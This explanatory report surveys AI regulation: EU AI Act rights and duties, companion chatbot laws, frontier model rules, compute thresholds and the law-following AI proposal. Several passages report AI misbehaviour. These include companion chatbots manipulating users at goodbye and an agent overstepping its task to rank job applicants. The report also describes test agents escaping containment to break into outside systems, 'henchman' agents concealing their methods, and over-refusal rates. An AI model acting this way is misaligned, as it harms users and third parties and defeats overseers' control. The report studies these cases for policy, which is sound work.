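A nurse in Ghent who is rejected for a hospital job after a program ranks the applicants could use Article 86 of the EU AI Act to ask the hospital what part the ranking played. She would first have to know about the ranking. The hospital should tell her, because Article 26 requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to inform people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. If the explanation shows that the program misread her diploma, she still has no right under the Act to a new decision. She would have to persuade the hospital or turn to discrimination law or the GDPR.

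Article 86 formally applies already, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027. Because of the exemption for systems already on the market by then, two nurses rejected by different hospitals in 2029 could have different rights, depending on when each hospital's supplier first sold its program.

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the AI Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The complainant need not be the victim, so a trade union could complain about a pattern that no single applicant could see. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision on her own case. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an authority's ruling on a complaint is legally binding, and a court can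 review it in full.

That review can take years. OQ complained in October 2018, and the data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, but only on how the German court should read Article 22. Few people would wait five years to contest a loan refusal, so most of the benefit goes to later applicants.

### Assessing rights before the first use

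Individual rights depend on somebody complaining, but the bank in Antwerp must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 even if nobody does. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to price life and health insurance have the same duty. The bank doesn't have to assess a program that ranks its own job applicants, but the hospital in Ghent probably has to assess its CV program, because the hospital provides a public service.

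The draft questionnaire for these assessments appeared on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it follows the contents listed in Article 27. An explanatory notice covers who must complete it and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version.

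ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had called for meaningful public consultation on the template and for guidance on carrying out the assessments. The Commission is now consulting, but on a finished draft. It is also recruiting organisations that use the systems for a test, but the announcement does not provide for a similar test with the people those organisations assess.

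A common template makes assessments easier to compare, which could help an authority find hospitals that have all overlooked the same risk. It also makes assessments easier to complete without much thought. Article 27 does not require the hospital to consult nurses or set a level of risk at which the hospital must give up the program. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to or copy from the impact assessment they must already complete under data protection law. This avoids duplicate work, but a document about data security may miss a harm such as the unfair loss of a job interview.

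### Companion chatbots

A label or an explanation does little to help the 15-year-old. Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations, and a user can depend on one even if she knows it is software.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 occasions on which users of popular companion apps said goodbye. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot tried to keep them talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Some people stayed out of curiosity or anger, so a longer conversation does not mean they enjoyed it.

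Several governments now regulate AI companions directly, and lawsuits by families over teenagers' deaths have added to the pressure to do so. California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law are in force. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025.

| | California | New York | China (December 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | Published for comment |
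| Reminders that it is a machine | Where a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, at least every three hours | At the start, and at least every three hours | At first use, at a new login and on signs of dependence |
| Reminders to take a break | For known minors, every three hours | None | After two hours of continuous use |
| Self-harm | A published protocol, with referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect it and refer users to crisis services | A human takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
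| Minors | Measures against sexually explicit material | No separate rules | A guardian must consent to emotional companionship |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The state can seek up to $15,000 a day | Regulators |

Only the Chinese draft deals with the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues examined. It would require providers to let users leave easily and forbid them from designing the service to make users dependent or to replace human contact. The two American laws mostly set out what the service must show or do at certain moments, and leave the rest of the design to the company. The EU has no law specifically on companion chatbots, though its ban on manipulation may apply in serious cases. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed companions in November as a possible subject for future advice.

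None of these duties depends on consent, whereas explicit consent can make an automated decision lawful under Article 22 of the GDPR. The difference makes sense, because a loan applicant consents to one decision that she can later contest, while a lonely teenager would be consenting to a product that may weaken her ability to stop using it.

There is little evidence yet on whether the laws work. California requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but the first reports are not due until July 2027. Even then, a rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting distress.

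The reminders may not help everyone. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that most users already know a chatbot is not human, and that repeating it could make an isolated person in distress feel more alone. They draw on related research and did not test the reminders themselves, so their argument is a reason to test the timing and wording before more states copy the three-hour rule.

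### Free speech and privacy

American companies can object that these laws interfere with free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict what people say and to make them say things. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, and "this is not a human" seems to fit that description. It is less certain that the rule extends from advertising to an ongoing conversation.

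Limits on what a chatbot may discuss are more open to First Amendment challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not proved that the games caused harm. A state could argue that a chatbot's output expresses nobody's opinion, or that the law regulates a product's design. The federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. No higher court has settled the question, so legislators have a reason to prefer reminders and referrals to bans on subjects.

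Protecting minors can conflict with privacy. A company must know which users are minors, and checking identity documents would mean collecting sensitive data from everyone. California avoids this by applying its special duties only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, but a company may then prefer not to find out its users' ages.

Detecting self-harm also means analysing very private conversations, and it can produce many false alerts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, that would be 1,500 people. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would raise 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones, so about 88 per cent of the people it flags would not have shown such signs.

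Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows an alert. Under the American laws, a person flagged by mistake sees a crisis line number and is briefly irritated. If a company used the same detector to trigger the steps in the Chinese draft, a stranger could read her conversation and call her mother. The stronger response might save someone who would ignore a crisis line number, but it needs a far more accurate detector or a second check before anyone calls.

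## Rules for general-purpose models and AI agents

The same general-purpose model may power a teenager's companion chatbot, write code for a bank and summarise patients' notes for a hospital. Nobody can judge the model's risks from its intended purpose, because it has hardly any purpose until somebody builds a product on it.

AI agents cause the same difficulty inside a single product, because they choose their own steps. Suppose that in 2028 the hospital in Ghent buys an office assistant that books rooms, answers email and updates spreadsheets. Its provider sells it for administrative work and says in all its materials that it is not for recruitment. A ward manager tells the assistant to make sure intensive care is fully staffed by June. It finds four vacancies in the rota, opens a folder of job applications, ranks the 60 nurses who applied and invites the top ten to interviews.

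Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, but the provider had excluded it and the manager had not asked for it. The AI Act moves the provider's duties to the hospital if the hospital changes the system's intended purpose, but nobody here decided to change it. An authority could argue that a manager who gives an agent a broad goal and access to job applications has accepted the steps it is likely to take. That argument seems fair, but it stretches a definition of intended purpose written for software that does what its manual describes. The other 50 nurses may never learn that a program ranked them, because the hospital may not know either.

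### Does the AI Act fit agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes, without stating it, that an AI system has clear boundaries when someone starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people around it have distinct roles. The assistant in Ghent fits none of these assumptions well. It can access whatever the manager's account can, its risks change with each new goal, and the provider and the hospital can each say that the other was responsible for the ranking.

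Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

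Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit AI agents badly, though robustness comes closest to what matters. Accuracy per step, for example, can be a poor guide to how often an agent completes its tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake spoils the task. It will complete 90 per cent of tasks with 10 steps, but only 37 per cent of tasks with 100 steps. Its provider could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy even though the agent fails most 100-step tasks. Another agent with the same accuracy per step might notice and repair its mistakes, and so complete nearly all the long tasks. Only tests of whole tasks would reveal the difference, and nobody can test every task a customer might give an agent.

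Agents are also hard to oversee, because people buy them to avoid checking each step. If the assistant asked the manager to approve all 200 steps of the staffing task, she would soon stop reading them, but if it reported only at the end, the invitations would already have gone out. A compromise is to require approval for steps that are hard to undo, such as inviting or rejecting an applicant. The manager would then at least find out about the ranking before anyone acted on it.

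Gardhouse and colleagues also think that agents worsen the problem of many hands, because each company in the chain knows less about what the others know. The developer of the underlying model may know that it tends to overreach on broad goals, but the hospital doesn't know this, and the developer doesn't know that the hospital keeps job applications in a shared folder. The Act is meant to close such gaps by making providers disclose information, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough when responsibility is so scattered.

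*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues more confidently that the Act covers agents. The Act never mentions them, which the paper considers a deliberate choice because the law regulates AI systems whatever their design. The Act's definition of an AI system already includes "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. When a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the model's developer has duties for the model and the company has duties for the agent.

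On this reading, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. The provider should therefore start by listing everything the agent can do, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it may affect. In Ghent, such a list would have shown that the assistant could open job applications. The paper also recommends using software outside the model to restrict an agent's privileges. If that software blocks the folder of job applications, the assistant can't open it even if the model ignores an instruction to leave recruitment alone.

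This answers much of the objection that agents have no clear boundaries, because their permissions are a boundary. It helps less with an agent that has a web browser and its own computer, since the list of its possible actions would include nearly everything a person can do online.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. Its provider therefore can't put it on the market. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents are not high-risk, and for those the main safeguards have to come from the rules on the models they are built on.

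### Regulating the developer's risk management

Legislators can require a model's developer to find out what the model can do and to manage the dangers, without having to decide what the model is for. Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act take this approach.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that number, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add models that used less computing power. Article 53 sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, and Article 54 requires providers outside the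 EU to appoint a representative there.

Article 55 sets out the further duties of providers of systemic-risk models. They must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The tests must include attempts to make the model misbehave.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed or to comply in another way. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which concerns only systemic-risk models, sets out roughly this procedure:

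1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of the model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and estimates each risk, normally with the help of outside evaluators.
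4. It compares the results with its own criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
6. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

The fourth step leaves the developer to judge what is acceptable, much as the firm in Lyon does for its CV program. But the stakes are higher, and the developer has no comparable errors to count, as the firm can count wrongly rejected nurses. Evaluators can measure how well a model answers questions about dangerous pathogens, but estimating the probability of an attack from that takes a lot of guesswork. The Code's main advantage over self-assessment in Lyon is that a public authority receives the developer's reasoning without having to ask for it.

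### Three American state laws

The United States has no federal law of this kind. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois became the third state when its governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York deliberately aligned its law with California's rather than adding a different set of rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). All three laws use the term *frontier model* for the most advanced general-purpose models.

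| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Full duties only above | No revenue limit | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
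| Published | Summary of the training content; summaries of the framework and model reports where this helps to manage systemic risks | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Outside check | Evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

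All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that New York exempts university research and requires large developers to register their owners. California, unlike New York, protects employees who report dangers. This protection could matter a good deal, because outsiders seldom see what happens in a laboratory before a release.

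The state laws deal only with catastrophes. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a *catastrophic risk* is the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without human supervision, or a model evading control.

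*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to rank applicants, and it rejects older women at all of them. The state laws don't treat this as a catastrophic risk, because no single incident injures anyone or destroys property. In the EU it might count as a systemic risk, because the EU's definition includes serious effects on fundamental rights.

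American rules, however, require companies to publish more. In Europe, the AI Office receives the full framework and the model reports, while the public may see only summaries. In California, anyone can read the framework and compare it with what the company does, though the company can remove passages to protect trade secrets or security.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from another think tank, defends this as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The weakness is that the states mainly enforce the company's own promises. A promise to "consider biological risks carefully" is almost impossible to break, unlike "we will not release a model that helps novices make a pathogen." A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publicity gives some protection, since journalists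 and rival companies will notice the change, but the laws set no minimum level of safety.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, adds an outside auditor. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The audit does not test whether the model is dangerous, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

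Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring outside checks, but both states dropped the requirement before their bills became law, according to CSIS.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

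The companies will therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but the auditors will start a month before they have common standards to check against. If those standards only require each company to have a procedure, the audits will have the same limitation as those in Illinois.

A voluntary accord is quick to adopt, and the administration has preferred it to legislation. CSIS describes a June 2026 executive order that likewise only invites companies to give the government access to their models before release. But a company can leave an accord when complying becomes expensive, which is when a safety commitment matters most. The accord also doesn't bind developers that never signed it.

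All three state laws let developers comply by meeting any future federal standard that the state accepts as substantially equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will accept one only if it requires outside audits at least as strict as the state's own.

### Measuring a model by its training

Both the EU and the three states use computing power to decide which models need the strictest rules. This is practical because developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, but they can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. The measure also doesn't depend on what the model is for.

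A threshold based on computing power measures how much computation went into a model, not what the model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods, not more computing power.

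If Anthropic counts operations as the state laws do, most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California law. The company would not have to publish transparency reports for those models or report critical safety incidents involving them, though California encourages incident reports. If any of Anthropic's models has passed 10^26 operations, the company still needs a safety framework for that model. A rival that kept every model just below that threshold would have no duties under any of the three laws, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models were.

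The EU's threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above it, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify this. Anthropic's disclosure therefore creates a much smaller gap in Europe.

The laws also differ in which computation they count. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. New York and Illinois do the same. The AI Act's recitals include everything meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, and expressly mention generating synthetic data (training material that another model produces).

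Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the first training run, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate practice problems with an older model. The European method gives a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's list omits synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total is only 9 × 10^25 and that the state law does not apply. If it updates the model a year later with another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the Californian total also rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model is a frontier model.

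Neither method counts the computing power a model uses after training. A developer can make an agent more capable without further training by running it for longer on each task or by having hundreds of copies work together.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 7 × 10^25 in 2027, below California's threshold, and 7 × 10^24 in 2029, below the EU's. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push more unremarkable models above both thresholds. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics raised both objections to SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

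*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. In California, a government department can only recommend new definitions, while New York's regulator can make rules itself. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation.

Computing power is probably still useful as a first filter, provided that an authority can add the models it misses. Someone also has to check the figures providers report. Kaplan noted that public estimates of Anthropic's training runs had typically been too high, so outsiders can't calculate them reliably. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the signatories object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to become able to verify providers'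 computing power and test results.

### The agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after leaving the environment meant to contain them. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack and found that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts a similar incident, disclosed by Google in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies.

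These incidents are a hard case for product law because nobody had bought the agents or used them for the wrong purpose, and the organisations the agents entered had no contract with the developers. The developers were testing the agents partly to find out how dangerous they were, as safety rules require.

The American state laws have no difficulty with the fact that it happened inside a laboratory. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development as well as its use, and a large developer must tell the state every three months about any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. But it is doubtful whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face has to be reported as an incident. In the Illinois text, which closely follows California's, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

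- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

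Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth could apply. A state would have to prove that the agents had deceived their developer, not merely escaped its notice. It would also have to show that the test wasn't designed to provoke such behaviour and that the risk of a catastrophe had risen. A developer could reasonably dispute each point. If the model had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the developer would have no duty to report.

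### Does the AI Act cover testing?

In Europe, by contrast, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days under the Code, even if nobody is hurt. It is uncertain whether the Act applies to tests before a release.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

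In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The companies have a serious argument that none of this falls under the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He also found it a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

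The Commission has given two answers. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk cover a model from the start of its main training run until its retirement. An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower answer, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

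The narrower version is easier to accept politically but harder to support from the Act's text. The Act applies when a provider places a model on the market, and a model can affect the market without being placed on it.

Another sentence in Article 2(8) looks more promising for the Commission, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. An accident in a test meant to stay inside a simulation fits this definition poorly.

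The Commission's best argument is probably Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. Including development would make little sense if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. The companies could reply that the duty begins only when they release a model, at which point they must look back at how they developed it. On that reading, the AI Office could examine a summer test only if the model later went on sale, so developers would have fewer duties for the models they consider too dangerous to release.

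The purpose of the exemption also favours the Commission. The exemption lets researchers experiment without the paperwork for a finished product, on the assumption that an unreleased system can't harm outsiders, but that assumption is no longer safe. The Court of Justice often interprets EU law according to its purpose, so the Commission has a reasonable chance, but a court can't remove an exemption just because circumstances have changed. Even if the companies win, other laws still apply to their tests, including those on computer crime and data protection.

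The Commission already seems to treat some testing incidents as reportable. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act on an incident in May, in which models left their test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Such a duty makes sense only if the Act covers at least some tests.

A broad reading could also discourage disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of the summer's incidents, but a company that expects disclosure to lead to an investigation may publish less next time. A legal duty makes reporting mandatory, but it works only if the authorities can find out what a company has left out. The Act's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, has already warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

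The matter was still open on 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Even a successful investigation might come too late to change much, because a developer can answer that it has retired the model and now uses another. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that the more important question is which powers could prevent the next incident. He suggests that regulators spell out the measures they can demand, such as limiting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. Such a limit would govern how companies run tests, which Article 55 now leaves largely to them.

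## Duties addressed to the AI system itself

All the duties described so far fall on companies, public bodies or the people who work for them. Suppose the director of the hospital in Ghent tells its AI office assistant to reject every nurse over 50 who applies and to record the reason as lack of experience. EU law generally forbids age discrimination in hiring, and a human clerk might refuse. An AI agent that only follows instructions will comply. The law can still punish the hospital, but only if somebody finds out, and there is no longer a clerk who might report it.

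*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require people to design agents that obey the law even when their users order them not to. The proposal concentrates on high-stakes settings, above all government, and on basic laws such as the core of criminal and constitutional law. For private companies, it leaves open how much the law should require before an agent goes into use.

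### A legal duty without legal personhood

A *legal person*, such as a company, has both rights and duties. Under the proposal, an AI agent would only be a *legal actor*, an entity that has legal duties and whose actions the law treats as its own. The assistant in Ghent could then break the law by rejecting the nurses, but it could not own money, sue anyone or claim a right to stay switched on.

The law gives rights to people in a coma, and in some countries to rivers, without expecting them to obey rules. It much more rarely imposes duties without granting rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical example is slavery, which they reject as a model, and they leave open whether AI systems might one day deserve legal protection. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) offers a less troubling comparison with Spain's "entities without legal personality".

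The reason for giving a machine duties is that it can act on them. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could recognise an attempted murder and retract its blade, O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Software that can read a statute and change its behaviour to comply is closer to that hypothetical knife than to an ordinary one.

The agent's duty would not excuse its developers, deployers or users, who could be liable for supplying or using an agent that does not follow the law. In practice, the duty would therefore work as a design standard that some person or company has to meet.

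### Law-following agents and "AI henchmen"

The paper contrasts a law-following agent with what it calls an *AI henchman*. Both are loyal to their *principal*, the person or organisation they act for. When the principal orders something illegal or would profit from it, the law-following agent refuses, while the henchman only weighs the possible legal consequences.

Suppose that rejecting the older nurses would save the hospital €50,000 but carry a 10 per cent risk of a €200,000 fine. The expected fine is €20,000, so a henchman would send the rejection letters. At a 30 per cent risk, the expected fine would be €60,000, and the henchman would not send them. A law-following agent would refuse in both cases.

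An AI henchman may therefore obey the law most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. Watching it do routine work may not reveal that it is a henchman. It could also serve a criminal better than a human accomplice, because it would not testify in return for a lighter sentence and its memory might be erasable. It might even hide its methods from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

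### The argument for requiring refusal

The case for law-following agents in government has four steps:

1. AI agents will do work that human employees now do.
2. Human employees can refuse an illegal order, and the law can punish them for obeying one.
3. An agent built only to obey does not refuse and has no punishment to fear, so replacing employees with such agents removes a check on whoever gives the orders.
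4. The law should therefore require agents to refuse illegal orders, at least where they exercise government power.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the third step with an example set in an American prison. A prisoner needs a daily medicine to save his sight. After he insults a guard, the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's order for the pharmacy to stop the medicine. His sight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf.

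Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner suffers the same injury but gets nothing. He cannot sue the agent, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person". He has no good claim against the pharmacy staff, because the agent deceived them, and in this example the state is immune from being sued directly.

### Would agents that refuse be worth having?

A government could avoid the danger by keeping agents out of such jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this may sometimes be right, but they doubt it as a general answer, mainly because officials may need trusted agents to supervise private ones that people can't follow unaided. They also expect competition with other countries to push governments towards automation, whatever the risks.

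Many employees obey illegal orders, and immunity rules or an employer's promise to pay the damages weaken the threat of punishment. The paper concedes that American law restrains prison officials far less than it should, but argues that even imperfect enforcement has some effect. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If the leader could use a thousand copies of one obedient AI agent instead, they might all comply.

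Prison or a fine can't deter a machine, so the proposal relies on design to make a legal duty effective. A speed bump slows drivers whether or not they fear a fine, and an agent designed to decline illegal orders would work in a similar way. The proposal compares this with company law, under which people may found companies only for lawful purposes and directors breach their duties if they intentionally have the company break the law.

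This reply assumes that engineers can build such an agent. Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can make legal compliance a durable part of agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues themselves write that current training methods don't strongly guarantee it. They suggest testing agents before use and keeping those that fail out of sensitive government work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, call such verification essential. If no agent passed, the requirement would amount to a ban, and people would keep doing the work.

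### Which law, and who interprets it?

Law is often vague, and an AI agent has to act before a court has decided what it means. Programmers can't translate terms like "reasonable care" into fixed rules, although earlier writers imagined them doing this with statutes. Language models can work with the original wording, but early results were uneven. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 applied rules correctly 82.2 per cent of the time but recalled them correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Models have improved greatly since, but better reasoning can't settle a question on which the law is undecided.

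An agent could judge whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule. It would have to disregard factors such as a bribed judge or missing evidence, which can change the ruling without making the act legal. Prediction is also little help with rules that rarely reach a court, including many that bind the executive. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent consult human lawyers in hard cases and perhaps take some legal risks, as people do.

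Some laws are unjust, and an agent that enforces them without hesitation could be worse than a reluctant human official. The paper argues against making agents obey every law and suggests that some disobedience is probably necessary for law to develop. It still favors law over values chosen by a developer, because elected legislatures make law and courts can resolve disputes about it. This argument depends on democracy. In a dictatorship, an agent designed this way would always carry out the dictator's decrees.

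A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier online version of the proposal, objected that an agent that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That might be true of an agent that followed everyone's preferences, but one that follows only the hospital director's has no reason to protect the nurses the director wants to get rid of.

Refusals can also be wrong. If a prison doctor lawfully stops a medicine because the prisoner is dangerously allergic to it, an agent that suspects abuse and keeps supplying it could kill the prisoner. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, which refused between 85 and 99 per cent of requests for forbidden content but complied with only 71 to 85 per cent of acceptable ones. An official whose agent refused even 15 per cent of lawful orders would soon look for a replacement. Pausing and referring the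 order to a second person would often be safer, though in the medicine case even a pause could do harm.

Someone has to decide what the law means for all these AI agents at once. If a single judge could do so, one mistaken ruling might change the conduct of a whole government overnight. One proposal is to use panels of judges drawn at random from across the United States. It leaves open what should happen when the president, who can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, orders agents to follow one they would otherwise reject.

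The idea has since attracted wider interest, but its supporters remain cautious. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" technology.

### Holding the people behind the system to a standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) instead regard AI programs as technologies that some people use and that affect other people, so the law has to decide which people should answer for them. On this view, a firm that uses an AI agent to manage clients' money should owe them the same high standard of care as if it had employed a human adviser.

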